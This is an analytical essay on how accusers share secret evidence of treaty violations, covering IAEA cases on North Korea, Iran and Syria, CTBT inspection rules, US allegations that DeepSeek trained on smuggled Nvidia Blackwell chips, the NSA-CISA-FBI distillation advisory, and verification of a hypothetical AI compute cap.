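An accuser can give its evidence to an international organisation that keeps it secret, checks it and announces a conclusion. Other governments never see the evidence, but the organisation has less reason than the accuser to mislead them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked this way since the early 1990s, with mixed results. The test ban treaty's organisation would find this much harder even if the treaty were in force, because it would have to pass an accuser's request and supporting data to the accused within six hours.

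### How an organisation protects evidence

Carnegie and Carson compare such an organisation to a bank vault and describe its work in three steps. First, it receives and guards the evidence. An intelligence team might brief a few senior officials in person and leave papers for them to lock in a safe, or a government might send large files over an encrypted link. Either way, the organisation needs a confidentiality system, with rules about who may see the evidence, secure places to store it and penalties for staff who reveal it.

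The organisation's specialists then test the evidence against what they know from inspections, public sources and other governments. If the organisation has inspectors, it can also send them to the place the evidence points to. It then publishes its conclusions without the sensitive details. If the inspectors have found something themselves, the organisation can publish that instead and no longer has to defend the original tip.

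Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, explains why national intelligence agencies and international inspectors need each other. The agencies are better at finding the first signs of hidden activity, while governments accept the inspectors as legitimate and let them in.

For this to work, the accuser must trust the organisation to keep a secret, and everyone else must trust it to judge the evidence competently and fairly. Carnegie and Carson think even a weak organisation could play this role if it has technical experts. But an organisation without inspectors can only compare one government's claims with another's, which doesn't help much when only one government has any evidence.

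Evidence shared in secret can also leak. The officials whom Carnegie and Carson interviewed said this was rare, because governments usually show their evidence only to a short list of vetted staff. One admitted that members expect a few states known for hacking to get into some of his organisation's systems. Carnegie and Carson reply that imperfect secrecy still makes sharing worthwhile if it sufficiently limits the accused's ability to adapt. That answer is fair when the accused is a small country, but weaker when it is Russia or China, which are among the states most able to break into such a system. If the accused reads the file, the accuser loses almost as much as it would by publishing.

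Ambiguous rules make leaks more likely. In a proposal for a new disclosure policy, IAEA staff admitted that nobody had defined the labels on the agency's restricted documents, and that each government handled the documents by its own national standards. The proposal appears in the National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*.

A government may also leak material on purpose. In November 2012 the Associated Press published a graph of nuclear yield calculations, apparently from Iran. It got the graph from officials of a country that wanted to build the case against Iran's nuclear programme. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) writes that the IAEA had probably already seen the graph and was debating whether it was genuine. If so, the leak exposed the agency's unfinished work to the public, even though the agency itself may not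 have leaked anything.

### Did governments share more after the IAEA's reforms?

Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked what governments told it about their own nuclear material. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it close to buildings they had been visiting. The agency then began accepting and acting on intelligence from member states about other members.

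Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, used this change to test their theory. They combined data on when governments had given intelligence to the agency with a list of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They concluded that once the agency could protect intelligence better, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. In their book, they made similar before-and-after comparisons for war crimes, trade and investment. The book also surveys the confidentiality rules of 106 organisations, according to the review *Briefly Noted* (2021).

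Better protection plausibly encouraged sharing, but the study can't easily separate the effect of the reforms from other changes at the time. The Soviet Union collapsed, and the United States no longer had to worry about a hostile superpower with staff and votes inside the agency. Governments had also just learned that routine inspections had missed Iraq's bomb programme, which would have made them keener to pass on tips under any rules. Carnegie and Carson themselves argue that the end of the Cold War made the reforms politically possible, so it could have caused both the reforms and the sharing, and there was no unreformed IAEA to use as a comparison.

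Secret disclosures are also difficult to count. Carnegie and Carson's *Replication Data for The Disclosure Dilemma* draws on documents from the IAEA, the CIA's reading room, the US National Archives and two research archives. Historians will never see some briefings, and those that left a public trace may not be typical. The public record could overrepresent disclosures from either before or after the reforms, because governments have had longer to declassify the earlier records, but the agency has spoken more openly about receiving intelligence since the reforms.

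The finding about suspected facilities is the less convincing of the two. More intelligence should at first produce more suspicions, so a fall in the number of suspected facilities might mean that the agency deterred cheats, or that they hid their work better. Several programmes also ended around 1991 for reasons unrelated to how the agency handled secrets. South Africa dismantled its bombs, Argentina and Brazil settled their nuclear rivalry, and Iraq lost the Gulf War.

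### North Korea: evidence of where to look

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors took samples to check. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows when the plutonium was purified. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and might therefore have more than it had declared.

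Nuclear waste would have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium North Korea had separated. American satellite photographs taken over several years showed what looked like two waste stores at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, and later showed the North Koreans trying to hide them under earth and trees. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, asked to inspect both sites. North Korea refused, calling them military sites unconnected with its nuclear programme.

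On 22 February the agency's staff showed the American photographs to its 35-member board in a closed session. Three days later the board gave North Korea a month to admit the inspectors. North Korea objected to the use of intelligence from a hostile country, and on 12 March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to report North Korea to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against.

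Many third states therefore supported an accusation that began partly with secret American evidence, which hardly ever happened in the public cases. The agency had its own samples, so members didn't have to rely on the United States for the central charge, and the photographs only showed where the missing proof might be. The vote doesn't clearly show how much the photographs persuaded members, though, because by April North Korea had openly refused an inspection and announced its withdrawal, and many governments would have voted to report it for that alone.

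The evidence was politically effective but did not lead to an inspection. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea could put off opening the sites, and it still had not opened them when it expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002. Nobody has publicly established how much plutonium it had made before 1992.

### Iran: evidence the accused could not examine

In July 2005 American intelligence officials showed the IAEA's leaders the contents of what they said was a stolen Iranian laptop, as *The New York Times* reported that November. The files described work on uranium conversion, tests of high explosives and a redesigned missile nose cone that could carry a nuclear warhead. The agency called this work the "alleged studies". Unlike the North Korean photographs, the files were the main evidence for the charge.

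Iran said the documents were forgeries and complained that it could not examine the originals. In May 2008 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form, and that the governments supplying the material had not authorised the agency to give Iran copies. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported in 2009 that these restrictions made it harder to discuss the matter with Iran in detail.

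The complaint had some merit. Experts check for forgery by examining paper, signatures, seals and the hidden data in computer files, and a few pages on an inspector's screen offer little of this. ElBaradei's staff had exposed the forged Niger documents in 2003 only after receiving copies. But Iran knew better than anyone what its own scientists had done. It did not dispute that some details in the files were accurate, and said the work was civilian or for conventional weapons. It could have supported that explanation by letting inspectors interview the scientists and visit their workshops, but it mostly refused.

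The agency looked for corroboration, and in November 2011, under its new head, Yukiya Amano, it reported that it had information from more than ten member states and its own enquiries, which it found credible overall. In December 2015, ten years after the first briefing, it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003, and had continued some activities after that. Some of the member states may have received their information from each other, so they may not all have been independent sources.

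In January 2018 Israeli agents stole about half a ton of files on Iran's weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that campaigns against the Iranian government, writes that the files revealed nuclear facilities the IAEA had not known about. Israel announced the theft on television, but it also gave material to the agency. In the next two years inspectors took samples at several undeclared places in Iran and found traces of processed uranium. The inspectors gathered this evidence themselves, and Iran could dispute it without seeing anyone's secret files, although the traces don't authenticate the laptop.

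### Syria: evidence that came too late

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large square building beside the Euphrates in eastern Syria. American officials had seen Israeli intelligence on the building that spring and believed it was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. But they did not brief the IAEA until 24 April 2008, when they also showed photographs from inside the building to Congress and the press. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, complained publicly that the agency should have received the information in time to check it.

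By then Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up another building on the site. Inspectors made one visit, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli bombs and would not let them return. The agency did not conclude until May 2011 that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. The following month the board found Syria in breach of its obligations by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, but the Security Council took no action.

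Carnegie and Carson's theory suggests that the United States would have briefed the agency early, since Syria was an adversary and the agency had been handling intelligence for more than a decade. The United States held back mainly for reasons other than protecting sources. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he wanted to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it, while Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, wanted it bombed. Telling the agency would have warned Syria. American officials said they kept quiet after the raid because publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate. Much of the intelligence also belonged to Israel, and governments don't normally pass on an ally's secrets without permission.

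A government that prefers a military solution, or fears a war, will withhold its evidence even from an organisation whose confidentiality system never leaks.

### Selective sharing and unfairness

Governments choose what to share, so they can give an organisation a thick file on a rival and nothing on an ally, and outsiders cannot know what they held back. *Briefly Noted* reports that the United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country does, which has led the agency to look harder at Iran than at Pakistan. The example is weaker than it sounds, because Iran promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of all its nuclear material. Pakistan never joined, so the agency has no right to search for its bombs. The general point still holds, and Carnegie and Carson accept that their solution gives well-informed states a subtle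 form of influence.

A one-sided choice of cases does not make the evidence in any of them false. A hidden Iranian facility would not become legal because the United States failed to mention another country's. Other governments with intelligence services can submit their own files. But most third states lack such services and can reasonably resent a system that catches only America's enemies.

An organisation can also become dependent on the states that supply it with intelligence. Russian diplomats for years called the IAEA's approach "intelligence-driven", while the agency called it "information-driven". According to Hibbs, they feared that bad information would give the United States and its allies cover for interfering in countries friendly to Russia. Iran's ambassador, claiming to speak for more than a hundred non-aligned states, accused Washington of using the agency to enter developing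 countries' "national security domain". These critics had grounds for suspicion, because American newspapers reported in early 1999 that the United States had used the work of UN weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

An international organisation could avoid depending on governments for intelligence by collecting its own. The IAEA, for example, employs people to analyse satellite images. But Carnegie and Carson doubt that governments would ever let an international body run informants or intercept messages, since it might use these methods against the governments that had approved them.

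An agency that accepts secret intelligence can best defend its credibility by having a record of rejecting claims it finds unconvincing. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rejected American claims about Iraq's nuclear programme, and he was right. That should have made the agency more believable when it later accepted intelligence on Iran, though it did not satisfy Russia. Hibbs adds that in a crisis the agency's credibility depends on one official, its director general.

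Even a careful organisation may be judging altered evidence. Hibbs notes that governments degrade photographs of another country's secret activities before handing them over, which makes the photographs harder to authenticate. Because this happens even when evidence is shared confidentially, it weakens the argument that the organisation sees what the public can't.

The most serious objection is that the accused cannot answer evidence it has not seen. The cases suggest a partial solution, which is for an organisation to use secret evidence to decide where to look and base its verdict on what it finds there. The accused can then challenge the findings without seeing the secret evidence. War crimes tribunals have faced the same problem. Western governments hesitated to give them secret evidence unless it would be protected, and Carnegie and Carson describe reforms that included more closed hearings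 and the use of intelligence as "lead evidence", which helps prosecutors find other proof.

Sharing secret evidence with inspectors works only if the accused state lets them in. When it refuses, as North Korea and Syria did, the inspecting organisation has to decide how much weight to give the secret evidence and the refusal itself. Some national courts let a security-cleared lawyer examine secret evidence on behalf of an accused person who can't see it. A neutral country's scientists could in principle do this for an accused state, but both sides would have to trust them, the accuser with its secrets and the accused with its defence.

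Politicians make the final decision, whatever the experts conclude. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012) explains that the IAEA's staff make technical and legal findings, while its board decides whether those findings amount to non-compliance, a term that has no agreed definition. The board took more than two years to find Iran non-compliant. The staff had reported breaches by Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt, but *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* calls the board's treatment of the four countries inconsistent. A confidentiality system can't correct that, because the board treated them unequally after receiving the evidence.

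The consequences of a finding can also damage an organisation's reputation. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations, partly because of the uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. Iran accused the agency of helping to bring about the attack and suspended cooperation with it.

### What the test ban treaty would allow

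If the CTBT entered into force, a state that suspected a secret test could first ask the other government to explain. Article IV, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), would give the accused 48 hours to reply. The accuser could also send its question through the 51-state Executive Council, which would tell every other party to the treaty about the question and any answer. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) finds that this procedure has received far less attention than monitoring or inspections. The procedure would suit an accuser with secrets to protect, because a state can ask about a particular day and place without submitting proof.

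A state could also request an on-site inspection at once. It may base the request on data from the International Monitoring System (IMS), "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or both. Satellite photographs and readings from a country's own sensors clearly qualify, but an informant's report does not seem to. National technical means must also be consistent with international law, including respect for sovereignty, so the accused state could argue that a hidden sensor on its territory or a tapped cable doesn't count.

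During the negotiations, China opposed letting states use national technical means in this way. It conceded in August 1996 as part of a compromise that made inspections harder to approve. An inspection needs votes from at least 30 of the 51 council members, rather than the 26 that make a simple majority. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The accuser and the accused may both join the debate but cannot vote.

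The allocation of seats means that an accuser needs votes from third states. North America and western Europe have ten seats and eastern Europe has seven. Even if all seventeen voted for an inspection, including Russia if it held a seat, the accuser would need thirteen more votes from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, though no state has ever requested one.

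| Time after the request | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The director-general acknowledges it |
| 6 hours | The accused receives it |
| 24 hours | The council and all other members receive it |
| 96 hours | The council votes |
| 6 days | Inspectors arrive, if the council has approved |
| 25 days after approval | Inspectors report progress, and a majority of the council may end the inspection |

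This timetable helps catch a violator but puts the accuser's sources at risk. The treaty's Protocol requires an inspection request to give an estimated place and time and include all the data on which it is based. The accused state receives this information before most council members do. The treaty's confidentiality rules mainly protect the state under inspection, and no provision allows the organisation to examine an accuser's evidence privately and vouch for it.

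An accuser could work around this by using its secrets as leads. If an informant reported a test, analysts could search the seismic records for that hour and submit only the seismic data. The formal case would then look weaker than one based on all the evidence, and the accuser would probably show more to friendly council members in private. The accuser would also risk punishment, since the council can respond to a frivolous or abusive request by charging it for the preparations and suspending its right to request inspections or sit on the council.

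The American accusations would have made weak inspection requests. The public charge against Russia in 2019 included neither a date nor a precise place. The charge against China included a date and a time, but no single inspection could have covered both positions that the organisation estimated for the events of 22 June 2020, because the Protocol limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres across.

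Waiting also destroys evidence. An underground nuclear explosion turns calcium in the rock into argon-37, a radioactive gas that inspectors can look for at the surface. Half of it decays every 35 days. Washington made its accusation 2,055 days, or about 59 half-lives, after the alleged test, when none of the gas would have been detectable. A team could still have looked for a cavity or, with the council's permission, drilled for longer-lived residues. If a government keeps its evidence secret for years to protect a source, inspectors may no longer be able to confirm it.

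### Other ways to share

An accuser doesn't need an international organisation to share evidence without publishing it, but each alternative reaches a different audience.

| Route | Who sees secret evidence | Who might be persuaded | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A few staff, sometimes the board | Member states, including third states | Slow; needs access to the site |
| CTBT inspection request, once in force | All members, including the accused | 30 council members | The accused sees the data within hours |
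| Briefing allies | A few trusted governments | Allies | Third states hear only conclusions |
| Private approach to the accused | The accused, in part | The accused | No outside pressure |
| Commercial satellite images | Nobody | Anyone | Shows only what is visible from above |

Briefing allies gives away the fewest secrets, because the accuser chooses who attends and how much they see. But NATO endorsed the accusation about Russia's 9M729 missile only after nearly five years of briefings, and an ally that is convinced still can't show a third state the evidence that convinced it.

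Approaching the accused privately can work when the accuser only has to ask a question. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a confidential commission to discuss compliance with their arms agreements. The following year the Americans asked about new silos at Soviet missile bases, which they suspected were for extra missiles. The Soviets answered that the silos were launch control posts. American intelligence kept watching and eventually agreed, according to a 1978 State Department account to Congress. The question revealed only that satellites had seen the silos, which the Soviets would have assumed anyway.

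If the silos had been for missiles, a private complaint would have let the Soviets stop without public humiliation. Private complaints also avoid the danger that news of one violation encourages others, which Carnegie and Carson's article on publicity describes. But a government that doesn't want to stop can deny everything, as Russia did for years about its missile. The American talks with China in 2026 carry the same risk. If Washington asks about one tunnel or one afternoon at Lop Nur, China learns what the Americans noticed and may give nothing in return.

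Commercial satellite images let an accuser support a secret finding with evidence that anyone can buy. The Biden administration used them this way before the invasion of Ukraine, and private researchers have published such images without official help. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published commercial images of two secret nuclear sites in Iran that an opposition group had named that August. In February 2003 IAEA inspectors visited one of them, the enrichment plant at Natanz. An official who releases a commercial image reveals which place interests the government, but not how sharp the government's own satellite images are or who told it where to look.

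The Syrian case shows the limits of this method. The same institute found the bombed building in commercial images in October 2007, six months before American officials said anything in public. The images showed a plain square building near a river that could have had many uses. Photographs taken inside the building persuaded most people, and these could only have come from someone with access to the building or to a Syrian official's files.

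## What have governments alleged about secret AI training so far?

No treaty limits AI training, so nobody can yet accuse a country of breaking one. The main accusations so far come from the United States and concern two kinds of American rules. Export controls bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, and AI companies forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing model. China has never promised to enforce either rule, but American officials still had to decide how much evidence to reveal, as they did with nuclear testing.

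### The allegation against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, shook stock markets in early 2025 with models that rivalled the best American ones. That December the news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells, then the most advanced chips from the American company Nvidia. Smugglers had supposedly installed servers containing the chips in countries where the sale was legal, waited for the server makers to inspect them, then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia called the story "farfetched" and said it had seen nothing to support it.

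Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports a similar claim, made on 23 February 2026 by an unnamed senior Trump administration official. The official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips, but would not say how Washington knew about the training or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

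Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. China's embassy in Washington complained about the "expansive use of export controls" but neither confirmed nor denied the charge. Reuters described the official's remarks as the US government's confirmation of the smuggling story, but the official was unnamed and showed no evidence, so the remarks confirm only that somebody in the government believes it. By contrast, General Ashley made the 2019 accusation against Russia under his own name.

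The prediction that DeepSeek would hide the signs made the charge very hard to disprove, because researchers who found no traces of Blackwells couldn't rule out that DeepSeek had removed them. Like DiNanno's claim about why China's army hid its tests, the prediction may also have hinted at a source. Unless the official was guessing, Washington had probably learned of the plan from a message or an informant.

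The remarks came during an argument in Washington over whether China should be allowed to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip. Two former Biden officials immediately cited the DeepSeek claim as a reason to refuse. But Morales (2026), in *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*, reports that the White House held off putting the company on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with China.

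### What the published model revealed

DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026. V4 is the obvious candidate for the forthcoming model, which the official had not named. Daily AI Bites' *Model Distillation Wars* (2026) described V4 as optimised for chips made by Huawei, a Chinese company. This is consistent with the official's claim, since a developer can train a model on one company's chips and adapt it to run on another's.

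DeepSeek also published V4's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. In November the researcher Will DePue found signs of Blackwells in them. He describes these signs in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

Before training starts, software fills a model with numbers that look random but are determined by a single number, the seed. The chip divides this work among its cores, so chips with different numbers of cores arrange the results differently. Training then changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original pattern. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced those traces. The smaller V4 model matched the layout of Nvidia's B200 or B300, and the larger one matched that of the GB200 or GB300, all of which are Blackwell chips.

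With so many combinations, some will match by accident. DePue calculates that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. For the six Chinese models in which he found Blackwell patterns, the strongest matches ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. His method was also right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and he reproduced the smaller V4 model's pattern on a Blackwell chip. He used to work at OpenAI, according to PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), and OpenAI has its own complaint against DeepSeek. But his background matters little, because anyone can download the weights and repeat the search.

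The official was therefore very probably right that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells. DePue's method identifies only the chip that produced the starting values, so DeepSeek could have trained the model on another kind of chip, though that would be odd. If DeepSeek used the same hardware throughout, he estimates that the larger model needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips for two to three months.

The weights don't show where the chips were, so DeepSeek could have used them in another country, perhaps legally. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June, American officials feared a gap in the rules had let Chinese companies buy Blackwells through foreign subsidiaries. The claims about Inner Mongolia and the broken export controls therefore still depend on the unnamed official's statements.

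DeepSeek evidently failed to remove this sign, perhaps because it did not know the sign existed. It knows now, and a developer could avoid leaving the sign by generating the starting values on an older chip. Publishing the evidence therefore made evasion easier, even though the evidence came from a private researcher. If American intelligence had been quietly using the same method, it has probably lost that method.

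A second accusation also fits DePue's results. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had acquired servers containing GB300s and used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. The post appears in ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Kratsios gave his name and a type of chip, so he ran a bigger risk of being proved wrong. DePue later found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched a GB200 or GB300. A match with the B200 would have counted against Kratsios, but the match DePue found can't confirm that Moonshot used the chips in Thailand.

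### The advisory on distillation

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Developers often do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The United States alleges that Chinese companies distill American models without permission, using false accounts because the American companies don't sell to China.

American AI companies made detailed accusations before the government did. In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek to a congressional committee, and Google described attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini model. Anthropic traced the activity through internet addresses, account details and patterns of use, according to TestingCatalog's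 *Anthropic reports distillation from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax* (2026). Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so the campaigns would have been hard to spot without comparing accounts.

Helen Toner (2026), a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese companies. That month, Kratsios wrote in a memo that the government "has information indicating" industrial-scale campaigns (quoted in PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*).

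On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a much fuller accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". For most of the companies, they gave rough dates and listed the American models involved. They also described how the companies hid their requests, for example by using resellers known as "transfer stations".

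The agencies presented their charges against each company as conclusions, without the logs, account names or messages behind them. The advisory is therefore a scrubbed disclosure, though an unusually long one. The agencies also did not separate what AI companies had told them from what they had collected themselves.

The kinds of claim give some indication of where the evidence came from. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory's signs of distillation include accounts with similar registration and payment details, and volumes of requests "far exceeding legitimate use". The AI companies and their resellers hold such records. But an American company sees only the requests and its own answers, not whether Moonshot used the answers to train Kimi K3 or whether anyone in Beijing knew. For those claims, the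 agencies must have relied on intelligence, tests of the Chinese models, or inference.

The list of 18 models that Moonshot allegedly distilled looks more like one copied from a reseller or from Moonshot's own systems than a summary of American companies' records. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away for anyone to run on their own computers, and OpenAI would have no record of requests sent to a copy running elsewhere. It also includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same model. This is speculation, but Moonshot's engineers can presumably make the same guess with better information.

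Some details of the accusation can't be right as written. The agencies claim that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At most three of the twelve existed when DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used most of the others to train later versions. But Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so DeepSeek could not have distilled them by the middle of that year. The most likely explanation is careless drafting, since the companies' own reports support the general charge. Still, it is a surprising mistake for three government agencies to make, because anyone can find it by checking the models' release dates.

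The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

### How China and other governments responded

China's commerce ministry called the U.S. accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also argued that distillation is common practice and that American companies distil Chinese models too. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP's requests for comment, according to *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

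The ministry had also combined a denial with a justification in July, when it answered the charge against Moonshot. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries commonly distil. The justification fits awkwardly with the denial, but it has some force. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that American AI companies face lawsuits for training on other people's copyrighted work. A third state may therefore see this as a dispute between companies that all copy others' work.

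Washington tried to win over other governments. In April the State Department told its diplomats to warn their host governments about models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up", according to a cable described by Raphael Satter (2026) of Reuters. The department also sent a formal protest to Beijing. Lawfare compared such measures to the ineffective ones the United States had used against Chinese theft of intellectual property for 20 years.

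No ally appears to have endorsed the distillation charges in public. In the advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI called for cooperation with "allied nations", but no foreign agency signed it. Allies do sign such documents when they agree and have a stake, as in August 2025, when agencies from a dozen other countries joined an American advisory about Chinese hacking of telephone networks. Perhaps Washington did not ask them this time. They also had less reason to sign, because the alleged victims were American companies and businesses in allied countries can use cheap Chinese models.

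### Evidence in court

Prosecutors can't convict a smuggler by saying the evidence is too sensitive to show. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge may let them replace a secret document with a summary, but only if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. If the government refuses to reveal something the judge considers necessary, the judge can dismiss the charges. So prosecutors prefer evidence that exposes no intelligence source, such as invoices, shipping papers and bank transfers.

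In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending restricted Nvidia chips to China through other Asian countries. They alleged that the group exported 400 chips, received $3.89 million from China and used a Tampa company that claimed to deal in real estate. In a separate case in Texas, a businessman and his company pleaded guilty to taking part in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Prosecutors said others in the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

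In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with diverting servers to China. According to the indictment, they used thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors. If that is true, The Information's story about evading inspections is less farfetched than Nvidia suggested, but the alleged scheme is not evidence that DeepSeek received any chips.

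An indictment is only an accusation, but the defendants can challenge it, and a guilty plea is better evidence than anything the government has published about DeepSeek. However, prosecutors only have to prove that someone knowingly exported restricted chips without a licence, not who finally used them or which model was trained on them. The Florida and Texas cases also concerned chips older than the Blackwell. American courts mostly deal with people the police can arrest, so their cases involve middlemen more often than the Chinese customers.

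### What could an outsider check?

| | DeepSeek allegation | Distillation advisory | Smuggling prosecutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind it | An unnamed official | Three named agencies | Prosecutors, before a judge |
| Evidence released | None | Dates, model names and methods, without the underlying records | Payments, shipping details and messages |
| What outsiders can check | The type of chip, from V4's weights | Whether the dates are possible | Evidence in court filings and at trial |
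| What they can't check | Where the chips were and how DeepSeek got them | Who sent the requests, what they trained, and what Beijing knew | Usually, who used the chips and for what |

The unnamed official released the least evidence, but outsiders have confirmed the central part of the official's claim better than most of the advisory. They could do this because of what DeepSeek published, rather than anything Washington disclosed. The agencies listed many models, but outsiders cannot match those lists to real requests without the American companies' records.

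The AI companies could release more of those records at less risk than an intelligence agency takes when it publishes an intercept, because no informant would go to prison. Publication would still show Chinese companies which habits gave them away, and some records contain innocent customers' data. An independent auditor could examine a sample in private and report whether it supports the charges, much as the IAEA does with intelligence on nuclear programmes. The auditor would also need the resellers' records, since a request that passes through a transfer station may reach the American company under someone else's name.

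DePue's check depends on the accused company giving its model away. Chinese developers have often done so, but they could stop, and a developer training a model in secret would have no reason to publish it.

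## Would an agreement limiting AI training face the same dilemma?

A state that broke an agreement on AI training would probably not publish the resulting model, so its accuser would need other evidence. No such agreement exists, but people have been drafting them for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would forbid members from developing AI far more capable than people.

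Suppose that several states, including two rivals, sign a simpler agreement that nobody on their territory will train a model with more than 10^26 operations. If one rival came to believe that the other had broken the agreement, it would probably face much the same disclosure dilemma as the United States did over small nuclear tests, because the evidence it could safely publish would show only that the other state was able to exceed the cap.

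### What evidence would the accuser have?

No government has yet faced this choice under an AI agreement, so the entries below are inferences from how the same sources work elsewhere.

| Source | What it could establish | Cost of publishing it | Could others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large data centre exists, and roughly when it opened | Low, since companies sell similar pictures | Yes |
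| Power data | A rough upper limit on the computing done there | Low for public grid records, high for a hidden sensor | Partly |
| Chip sales records | How many chips a buyer received | Moderate: may expose an informant or a company's customers | If the sellers open their books |
| Insiders | The size, date and purpose of a run, and who approved it | Very high: the informant may go to prison or worse | Hardly |
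| Intercepts | What engineers and officials said about the run | High: the accused switches channels | Hardly |
| Access to computer networks | The training records themselves, or the model | Very high: the accused finds and closes the way in | Only if the accuser releases the files, and then people may call them forged |

Satellite images are of limited use because finding a data centre is very different from finding out what it is doing, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The study, published by the RAND research institute, treats them as a supplement to stronger methods.

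Power data can say a little more. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about 130 megawatts. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, which is an assumption, then:

100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

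The site would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. If an accuser knows that a data centre drew 130 megawatts for three months, they can infer that it could have performed enough operations to reach the cap three times. But the operator might have used the data centre to answer customers' questions, or to train many smaller models that the agreement allows.

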